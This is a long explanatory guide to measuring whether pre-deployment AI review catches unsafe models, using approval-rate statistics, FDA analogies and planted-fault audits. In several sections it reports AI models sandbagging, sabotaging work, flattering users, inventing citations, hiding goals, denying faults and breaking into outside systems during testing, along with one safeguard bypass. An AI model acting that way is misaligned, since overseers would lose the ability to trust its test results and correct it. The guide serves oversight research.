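# How to Evaluate Whether a Pre-Deployment AI Review Process Works

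## What pre-deployment AI review is, and what it means for it to work

Pre-deployment AI review is the process of examining an AI model before release to decide whether to release it, and on what terms. Developers review their own models, government agencies test some of them, and private evaluators check the developers' work. Reviewers look mainly for severe dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks.

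The *review process* consists of the tests, the reviewers, the rules, and the person or body that makes the release decision. The *applicant* is whoever seeks approval, which may be a company before a regulator or a product team before its own company's reviewers. A *submission* is one model version that the applicant submits for a stated use. An applicant can submit the same model once for a small group of vetted customers and again for the general public, and the right decision may differ. A review can end in approval, restricted approval (release on conditions, such as a limited set of users), delay, or refusal.

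### Who reviews, and what they can decide

The companies themselves hold most of the formal power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The framework sets two danger thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI classified a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so its release required stronger safeguards.

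The board committee can also halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed the testimony but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened.

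Other developers have written comparable policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists recurring features, including a schedule for evaluations, conditions for halting development, and internal and external oversight. The policies still differ in their details. Review is also no longer limited to public launches. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own protections, so a submission may concern use by the company's own staff.

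On paper, US government review is voluntary for developers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after his administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to determine which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for that determination and may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer may also help choose those partners. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the partners' early access, which may come well before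 a public launch.

The order expressly states that it is not a licensing or preclearance requirement, so the agencies formally have nothing to approve or refuse. They have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out in its WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The administration finalized the framework in August but has not published it, and in November it declined to produce key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

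The government has gone further in practice than the text. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing. An evaluator can record the GPT-5.6 case as a restricted approval, which it was in effect, without settling the legal argument. The action against Anthropic was a withdrawal, because the models were already public, and it is at most evidence about whether an earlier decision to release them had been sound.

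The Commerce Department also houses a testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes a mandatory government checkpoint. Companies take part by choice, so CAISI can inform a release decision but does not make it.

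Private evaluators are in a similar position, though some now work very close to the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilot has protocols for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

What an evaluator receives depends on the job. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, an evaluator rerunning a company's test may need a nearly identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rubric. An evaluator checking the reasoning behind a release needs the safety claims, the evidence for them and the criteria for acceptance. Some developers want to put all this into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier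 AI training* describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working towards. Evaluators can also attack the safeguards using their own methods instead of the company's. The Forum's members regard outside assessment as a complement to internal decision-making, not a replacement.

### Compliance, test validity and correct decisions

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the procedure behind the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, calling the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress also criticized the procedure, but allowed that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both can be correct, because officials can reach the right decision through a flawed procedure.

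Compliance is whether people followed the procedure, which an auditor can usually check from documents. Not For Private Gain, for example, found OpenAI's compliance with its Preparedness Framework inconsistent. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but in September 2026 the text was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new corporate structure. OpenAI had also rated Astra Critical before the framework specified any safeguards for that level. These shortcomings could well lead to bad decisions, but they do not establish that any particular release was unsafe.

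A test is valid if it measures the danger its designers had in mind. In one of the Frontier Model Forum's examples, the worry is the ability to make a weapon, but a biology test may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead. "Capture the flag" exercises, in which the model hunts for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system, may reward puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill. A test can also be so hard that a dangerous model fails it. Tests also need to cover enough of the ways a model can fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures during limited internal use that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. The company paused access after these failures.

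An evaluation of a review process has to find out whether the decisions were right, meaning that reviewers stopped unsafe submissions and let safe ones through. A company can follow every step, use sound tests and still release a dangerous model, because the decision-makers misjudged the results or nobody thought to test for the danger. The evaluation considers validity when a decision turns out to be wrong and someone needs to know why. Even from a careful outside check of the company's reasoning, which the Forum calls a holistic review, an evaluator learns only that the argument for release was good, not that its conclusion was true.

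To judge whether a decision was right, the evaluator needs a standard for "unsafe" that was set before the review began. An *unsafe submission* is one that, by this standard, should not be released as proposed. A workable standard might count a submission as unsafe if skilled testers, given one week and ordinary customer access, can get the model to break into a fully updated system. If the deciding body can change the standard afterwards, it can make any decision count as right. The US framework is vulnerable to a version of this problem because the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and determines which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside can catch errors.

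"Critical" and "covered frontier model" describe what a model can do. Whether it is safe to release depends on the whole proposal, including the safeguards and the intended users, so a high capability rating is not a finding that a submission is unsafe.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose an applicant has put forward ten submissions, the reviewers have approved or refused each one, and someone knows the truth about all ten.

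| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 (false approval) | 3 | 4 |
| Safe | 5 | 1 (false refusal) | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

A *false approval* is the approval of an unsafe submission, and a *false refusal* is the refusal of a submission that was safe to release. The reviewers made one of each. Two rates follow from the rows:

- Sensitivity = unsafe submissions stopped ÷ all unsafe submissions = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%
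- Specificity = safe submissions approved ÷ all safe submissions = 5 ÷ 6 = 83%

The *base rate* is the share of all submissions that are unsafe before any review, here 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who refused all ten submissions would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. One who approved all ten would have a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, and would still get six of the ten decisions right. With a stricter threshold, the same reviewers tend to catch more unsafe models but also refuse more safe ones. A review has become better at telling safe models from unsafe ones only if one rate rises and the other doesn't fall. How much of one rate to give up for the other depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

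The same mistake also gives different error rates depending on the denominator. The review approved one of the four unsafe submissions, which is 25%. One of the six approved models is unsafe, which is 17%. A reviewer trying to improve the process would want the 25%, while a customer choosing among approved models would care more about the 17%.

### Why nobody can simply fill in the table

In practice, nobody knows whether each of the ten models is safe. The worst gap is in the "Refused" column, because a refused model never goes into use and nobody sees what it would have done. Even if the evaluator has correctly sorted the six approved models into five safe and one unsafe, the four refused models could be safe or unsafe, so the same record could come from an excellent review or a worthless one. If all four were unsafe, sensitivity was 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and specificity was 100%. If all four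 were safe, the reviewers stopped no unsafe models, so sensitivity was 0%, and specificity was 5 ÷ 9, or 56%.

Approvals are hard to judge too, because serious harms may be rare or take years to appear. If an unsafe release has a one-in-ten chance of causing a visible incident in its first year, about nine out of ten false approvals will look like good decisions a year later. When something does go wrong, people may not trace it to the model straight away. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, and according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Those models had not been released, but incidents caused by released models are just as hard to trace.

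The number of cases is also small. Kolter's testimony covered two formal requests for delay, too few for a reliable statistic. In the example, where the reviewers stopped three of four unsafe submissions, a single different decision would have changed sensitivity by 25 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values consistent with the result, runs from about 19% to 99% by the standard exact method, so the result barely narrows down how good the reviewers are.

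Any useful method has to get around at least one of these obstacles, for instance by giving reviewers test submissions whose faults the evaluator already knows.

### Restricted approvals and delays

Many real decisions are neither a yes nor a no, and forcing them into the table hides what the reviewers did. It is better to record all four outcomes separately and to ask, for each restricted approval, whether the original proposal was unsafe and whether the restricted release is safe. If both are true, the reviewers stopped an unsafe submission and the restriction worked. If the original was unsafe and the restricted version still is, they made a false approval with conditions attached. If the original was safe, the restriction was unnecessary. Unnecessary restrictions do real harm, but less than false refusals, and should be counted separately.

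When an evaluator needs a single sensitivity figure but cannot yet tell whether a restriction worked, they should report the range of possible values. Suppose one of the three correct refusals in the example had instead been a restricted approval. Sensitivity would be 75% if the restriction removed the danger and 50% if it did not.

A delay is an unfinished decision, so the evaluator classifies it in the table by what happens next. If the applicant changes the model or its safeguards in the meantime, the changed version is a new submission with its own entry, and the original counts as stopped. If the same version is later released, the outcome is an approval, and the evaluator records the lost time beside it. GPT-5.6 would be recorded as a submission for open access that received a restricted approval on June 26 and, assuming OpenAI did not change the model in between, a full approval about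 12 days later. Delays that result from a request for more data, like the ones Kolter described, belong in the record too, even though nobody formally ordered them.

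## Recording decisions and interpreting approval and refusal rates

An evaluator can only judge decisions that somebody wrote down. The basic tool is a *decision register*, with one entry for every submission. Reviewers should open the entry when the applicant first approaches them. If they wait until there is a decision to record, they will leave out every applicant who gave up earlier. An entry might look like this invented one:

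| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Submission and proposed use | Model K, for the general public, through a chat app |
| Exact version | Build 14, with the March 3 safety filter, no web access |
| Dates | First contact March 2, tests March 5–19, decision March 24 |
| Evidence seen | Company's hacking tests, one-week attack by an outside evaluator, no biology results |
| Each reviewer's view before discussion | A: approve. B: refuse. C: restrict |
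| Decision | Restricted approval |
| Conditions | Vetted business customers only, until the filter survives a second attack |
| Reasons | The outside evaluator got past the filter in two hours |
| What happened next | Company replaced the filter and submitted build 15 on April 9 (separate entry) |

The exact version matters because reviewers often test a different version from the one customers get. Developers sometimes give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute, versions with weakened safeguards so that its staff can look for national security risks, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). If the register holds only a model's name, nobody can tell later whether the reviewers missed a fault or never saw the version that had it.

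Reviewers should write down their views before they meet. Discussion tends to pull people towards one answer, and the register would then not show how much they had disagreed. The evidence field should also list missing evidence. In the example, the reviewers had no biology results, and that gap would be the first thing to look at if someone later used Model K to work on a pathogen. People should be able to add to an entry but not overwrite it.

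### Withdrawals and informal warnings

Suppose 50 proposed releases reach a review office in a year. The reviewers approve 36 and refuse 4. Applicants withdraw another 6 after hearing that a refusal is likely, and the last 4 never become formal applications because a reviewer warned the company off at an early meeting. The office can now report three different approval rates:

- formal decisions only: 36 ÷ 40 = 90%
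- with withdrawals: 36 ÷ 46 = 78%
- with withdrawals and early warnings: 36 ÷ 50 = 72%

The 90% figure makes the office look more lenient than it was. If the ten missing models were mostly unsafe and the warnings kept them off the market, the figure also leaves out some of the reviewers' best work.

Drug applications can also stop before the regulator approves or refuses them, and a count of approvals and refusals would miss these cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can decline to start a full review by sending a refuse-to-file letter. Moderna received one for a flu vaccine, and the drug company PTC withdrew its application for Translarna after 12 years of trying, according to items collected on the page for Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?*.

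With AI, the informal step may be a bug report. SecureWorld describes how CAISI's work with Anthropic uncovered ways around the company's safeguards, such as falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed something, and how Anthropic then patched them. When this happens before a release, the register should include both the version that the review stopped and the one it approved, because a list of launches would show only the approval.

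Where review is voluntary, as it formally is in the United States, a company can withdraw a model from review and release it anyway. The evaluator therefore needs to follow each withdrawn model and count it as stopped only if the company dropped or changed it.

### What an approval rate depends on

Even a complete register gives an approval rate that is hard to interpret. If every submission ends in approval or refusal, and b is the base rate, then:

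approval rate = (1 − b) × specificity + b × (1 − sensitivity)

The approval rate counts both the safe and the unsafe submissions that reviewers approve. If 5 of 100 submissions are unsafe, a good review might catch 80% of the unsafe ones (a sensitivity of 0.8) and approve 98% of the safe ones (a specificity of 0.98). On average, the reviewers would then approve 95 × 0.98 = 93.1 safe submissions and 5 × 0.2 = 1 unsafe one, so about 1.1% of the 94.1 approvals would be unsafe.

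A second office might refuse the same number of submissions at random, and a third might approve every unsafe model and refuse only safe ones.

| Review | Safe approved | Unsafe approved | Total approved | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 93.1 | 1.0 | 94.1 | 1.1% |
| Random | 89.4 | 4.7 | 94.1 | 5.0% |
| Worst possible | 89.1 | 5.0 | 94.1 | 5.3% |

All three have an approval rate of 94.1%. Someone who saw only that number could not tell the good review from the lottery.

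The approval rate can also change because the submissions change, even if the reviewers apply the same standards. If 20 of the 100 submissions are unsafe instead of 5, the good review approves 78.4 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, and its approval rate drops to 82.4%. A newspaper might wrongly report that the reviewers had become stricter. The share of approved models that are unsafe also rises to 4.9%, almost as high as under the lottery in the first example.

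The approval rate limits sensitivity, because reviewers cannot stop more unsafe submissions than the total number they refuse. Sensitivity is therefore at most the refusal rate divided by the base rate of unsafe submissions. If 10 submissions in 100 are unsafe and the reviewers refuse only 4, their sensitivity cannot be above 40%. To use this limit, the evaluator needs an estimate of the base rate that doesn't come from the reviewers' own decisions.

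### First-cycle approval of new drugs

The FDA's much longer record shows how easily people can misread a trend in approvals. The usual measure is the *first-cycle approval rate*, the share of applications that the agency approves on its first review. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (2014), Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA studied 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved 151 of them, exactly half, on the first cycle. It approved another 71 after the companies resubmitted, with a median delay of 435 days. The remaining 80 had not been approved by the end of the study.

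The FDA's annual report on new drugs for 2018 gives a far higher figure. Of the 59 novel drugs that its main drug center approved that year, 56, or 95%, had passed on the first cycle. This percentage leaves out every drug that the agency turned down and never approved. Calculated the same way, the older study's figure is 151 ÷ 222, or 68%. The different denominator therefore accounts for about 18 of the 45 percentage points between 50% and 95%, leaving a difference of about 27 points. Even this comparison is rough, because Sacks and colleagues grouped drugs by when companies submitted them, while the annual report groups them by when the agency approved them.

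Even if the rise from 68% to 95% is real, it has several possible explanations. Companies may have sent in better applications, perhaps after more advice from the agency, which would lower the base rate of flawed applications. Reviewers may have made fewer mistaken refusals. They may also have become more lenient and approved drugs that their predecessors would have sent back. Of these, only greater leniency would be a problem. An evaluator would have to look at how the approved drugs later performed to tell these explanations apart.

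### What a clean record shows

A review body may prefer to point out that none of the models it approved has ever caused a disaster. Suppose it has approved 40 models and knows of no failures. If each approved model fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 40 is (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

If the true failure rate were above 7.2%, the chance of seeing no failures in 40 approvals would be less than 5%. This makes 7.2% the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of approvals gives a quick approximation, which here is 7.5%.

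After 40 approvals with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 14. The good review in the earlier example, with 1.1% of its approved models unsafe, would produce a clean record of that length about 65% of the time. The lottery, with 5% unsafe, would produce one about 13% of the time. A clean record is therefore some evidence for the good review, because it is about five times as likely under that review as under the lottery, but it doesn't rule out the lottery. Getting the upper bound below 1% takes 299 approvals with no failures, and few AI review bodies are likely to have that many soon.

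The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If people notice only half of them, the bound doubles to about 14%. If they notice one in ten, it rises to 72%, and the clean record is almost useless as evidence. The calculation further assumes that the approvals are independent. Forty updates of the same four models, all behind the same safety filter, are far from 40 independent trials, because one flaw in the filter could affect all of them.

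### Public counts of AI reviews

The public record for AI is limited. SecureWorld reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The article does not give the number of unreleased models or what happened to any of them. CAISI's assessments are not approvals, so they should not be counted in the calculation above.

There appears to be no public tally of outcomes from CAISI or its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which also tests models without licensing them. A useful tally could be short, listing for each assessment whether the model was already public and whether the developer then changed, restricted or postponed it, or released it as planned. SecureWorld similarly argues that CAISI's credibility will depend on whether its work changes what companies release, not on how many models it has tested.

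Companies' own reviews have the same gap. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's board committee had twice formally requested a delay, but an evaluator can't calculate a rate from this without knowing how many releases the committee had considered.

### The FDA's refusal letters

The FDA's experience shows how a regulator can publish its refusals, and how hard it is to keep doing so. When the agency decides it cannot approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* that lists the problems. It generally kept these letters confidential for decades, but in July 2025 it published more than 200 of them, for applications from 2020 to 2024.

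All the letters in that first batch concerned drugs that the agency had since approved, so a reader who had only this batch might conclude that a refusal is just a delay. The agency later added letters for unapproved drugs, including one for Lykos Therapeutics' MDMA therapy, and promised to publish new letters promptly, according to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*. The database, described on FDA's *Complete Response Letters* page, now covers both groups. Readers still can't calculate an approval rate from it, because it contains only refusals and not the total number of applications.

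The FDA's refusal letters are valuable mainly for the reasons they give. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the press releases the companies issued afterwards. The press releases contained only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusal, about 14%, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. The FDA says companies left out its requests for a new clinical trial about 40% of the time. An evaluator who tries to reconstruct an AI review from the developer's launch announcement should expect similar gaps.

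The interpretation of a refusal count also depends on the reasons for the refusals. Of 14 letters that the FDA released in July 2026, most cited problems with product quality or manufacturing facilities and only three cited clinical issues, according to an analysis reported by PharmaVoice. Most of the letters were therefore not evidence that a drug had failed its trials. An AI register likewise needs to distinguish models that reviewers found dangerous from those with incomplete paperwork.

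Publishing refusal letters seems to have made companies more honest, but the evidence is weak so far. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the bank TD Cowen, said companies now seem to give more detail about refusals, but Baral had not seen this formally measured. Repeating the 2015 comparison on recent letters would measure it. The regulatory consultant Steven Grossman expects both companies and the FDA to write differently now that they know the public will read what they write. That could make the letters clearer or less frank. An AI review body can reduce the risk of less frank records by keeping a full internal register and publishing a summary.

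The policy has been unstable. In April 2026, a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company to stop publishing the letters, and the agency paused. The health department confirmed the pause to Fierce Biotech in July, and within days the FDA posted a new batch. Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters in it and BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16, so even a simple count by outsiders can be uncertain. In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agency appeared to have paused again.

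Some of the opposition is legal. The petition argued that the FDA had broken with decades of practice without adequately explaining why (PharmExec, 2026). Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates the agency's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Labor is another obstacle. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who decided against publication, later said the problem had been the staff needed to black out trade secrets, not industry's objections, according to Life Science Leader. An AI review body could avoid much of that work by putting confidential details in separate fields from the start.

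### Secrecy and the unpublished US framework

The US government has kept even the rules of its AI review private. The White House went over the finished framework with invited companies in early August 2026 but did not plan to publish it, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them, so that it falls below the danger threshold without becoming safer. A hostile government could learn from the tests which attacks American officials know how to detect. The June executive order classifies both the hacking benchmarks and the threshold for covered models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order does not classify the framework.

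Critics have focused on that difference. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy helps the biggest developers. The preview had mostly excluded smaller and open-source developers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, writes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, among other things. They therefore cannot work out how many models the government should have reviewed or what share of those it approved.

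The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for documents showing the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority behind the process, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30, it withheld another 30 records in full, including the seven-page framework itself, despite what The Information describes as an agreement with the nonprofit in September. The government cited national security, confidential business information and the privacy of internal deliberations, among other grounds, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

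These arguments are much weaker for counts of decisions. Nobody can train a model to pass a test by learning that the government reviewed 12 models last year and asked for changes to 3. The government's reply to the lawsuit shows how to publish a count without the contents. It came with an index listing the dates, lengths and types of the withheld records. The index showed that 28 of the 30 records were messages officials sent to AI developers between June 25 and September 17 about which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. A review body could publish its decisions in much the same form.

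The best objection to publishing the tally is that the numbers are small. If only three companies submit models in a quarter and one is refused, competitors and investors may guess which one. A foreign government might also infer that a particular company has built something unusually dangerous. Publishing annual totals after a delay, with the rarest outcomes combined, would reduce this risk but would also make the figures less useful.

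Another option is to show the whole register to an outsider with a security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's standards for AI evaluation while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. They could also audit the register, confirm that it includes the withdrawals and informal warnings, and publish the totals.

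## Testing the review with planted faults

A register shows what the reviewers decided, but not which submissions were unsafe. The most direct solution is for the evaluator to prepare submissions with *planted faults*, defects that the evaluator knows about and the reviewers do not, and count how many of these submissions the review stops. This measures sensitivity without waiting for an incident, and the evaluator knows whether a test submission was unsafe even if the reviewers refuse it.

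The US Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the testers know. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite both examples and propose similar tests for the people who check AI agents' work inside AI companies. Their employer, Apollo Research, has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

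### Setting up the test

The evaluator starts from the review's remit, meaning the dangers it is supposed to catch, and plants several faults of each type. A set might include these:

| Part of the remit | Planted fault | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | The model can do far more than its test scores suggest | Refuse, or restrict to vetted users |
| Safeguards | The safety filter does not cover one of the product's features | Delay until the company fixes it |
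| Hidden goals | The model sabotages some of its work | Refuse |
| Evidence | The main test results come from an older build | Delay until the company repeats the tests |

Somebody outside the review team then has to confirm that each fault is real. Otherwise the evaluator may blame reviewers for missing a fault that isn't there. The UK's AI Security Institute set numerical rules for this in an exercise on *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A flawed model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test once the testers unlocked its full ability. A clean model could score at most five points below the model it came from.

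The test needs clean submissions to catch a reviewer who refuses everything. They should have some odd but harmless features, as real models do. "Clean" can only mean that nobody knows of a fault, so reviewers may find a real problem in one of these submissions. If they do, the evaluator should drop that submission from the calculation instead of recording a false refusal.

Reviewers should not know which submissions are tests or what share of them have faults. A reviewer who expects every second model to be faulty will search harder than usual. The applicant's name can also affect decisions. *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* (Henry, 2016) describes an experiment with mock submissions to an orthopedic surgery journal, in which reviewers were more likely to recommend a paper from distinguished authors than one from anonymous authors. The evaluator should therefore divide faulty and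 clean submissions evenly between famous and obscure applicants.

The evaluator also has to set the scoring rule before the first review, so that no one can later count a vague worry as a success. In the sandbagging exercise, the auditors won only if they put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every flawed model and at 50% or less for every clean one. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

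The scoring rule should record "fault found" and "release stopped" separately. Reviewers may find the fault but company leaders may release the model anyway, or reviewers may miss the fault but reject the model for an unrelated reason. Sensitivity depends only on whether the review stopped the release. The evaluator needs both figures to know what to fix, because better tests will not help if decision-makers ignore the results.

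### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator mixes 24 faulty submissions and 12 clean ones into a year of ordinary work. The reviewers find 18 of the 24 faults and stop those releases, but approve the other six faulty submissions. Sensitivity is 18 ÷ 24 = 75%.

The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

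Here p is the observed proportion (0.75), n is the number of faults (24), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 55% to 88%, or about 53% to 90% by the exact method. For the four unsafe submissions in the earlier two-by-two table, the exact interval was 19% to 99%. With 24 faults, the evaluator can rule out a review that catches only half of such faults, but can't tell one that catches 60% from one that catches 85%. Narrowing the interval to about ten points on either side would take roughly 72 faults.

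If the decision-makers had approved three of the 18 models despite knowing about the faults, the reviewers would still have found 75% of the faults, but sensitivity would have been 15 ÷ 24, or 62.5%.

The clean submissions give an estimate of specificity. If the reviewers approve 10 of the 12, specificity is 83%, with a Wilson interval of about 55% to 95%. The evaluator should not use this set to estimate how many approved models are unsafe in practice. Six of the 16 approvals were unsafe, but that share depends on the evaluator having made two thirds of the submissions faulty. To use the 75% sensitivity in an overall judgement of the process, the evaluator needs a separate estimate of how often real submissions are faulty.

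The calculation also assumes 24 different faults. If six panels each review the same four faulty models, the evaluator has 24 results about only four faults.

### Exercises with deliberately flawed AI models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 flawed models for practice. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flatter users, some invent citations about AI safety, and some subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behavior appears in four of the models, because the researchers combined two ways of training it in with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

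An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, then investigated each one. After writing a fixed amount of text, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another AI model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the flawed model to continue as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that examine or alter a model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall. One of these, meant to make the flawed models more honest, cut success to 22.3%, partly because the models often confessed to faults they did not have. The agent also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs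 where it had a simpler text-continuation tool, without the second model, it never used the tool.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors. If an evaluator used only one training method, the detection rate could therefore differ by more than a factor of two depending on which method it was.

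AuditBench measures how well an agent identifies a fault that it knows is there. The set has no clean models, so even the 58% is not a sensitivity in the sense used here. A real reviewer must first decide whether there is a fault, and doesn't get ten guesses at what it is. Newer agents would probably do better than Haiku 4.5.

Human auditors have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, classified all five correctly within two hours, with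 help from an automated auditor.

On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarizing and averaging thousands of test conversations. Bowman found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Reviewers who see only summaries could easily miss such models. Catching all three is weak statistical evidence, because by the exact method it is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 29%. The researchers had also not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

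The British sandbagging exercise was much harder. The flawed models hid their abilities, and some of the clean ones had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two flawed models and accused all three clean ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they caught the flawed model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Calling every model flawed would have earned the same score. An exercise without clean models would have shown the improvement in detection but not the auditors' tendency to accuse clean models.

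Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and so few models are not enough to estimate error rates. None of these exercises tested a complete review process, either. They measured whether auditors found faults, but did not present the findings to the people who would normally decide on a release.

### Errors inserted into scientific papers

Medical journals ran similar tests decades earlier. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues sent an invented paper with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 reviewers who responded found about a third of the major errors. Those who recommended rejection found 39%, while those who recommended acceptance found 17%.

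For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. The researchers randomly varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports, but neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found.

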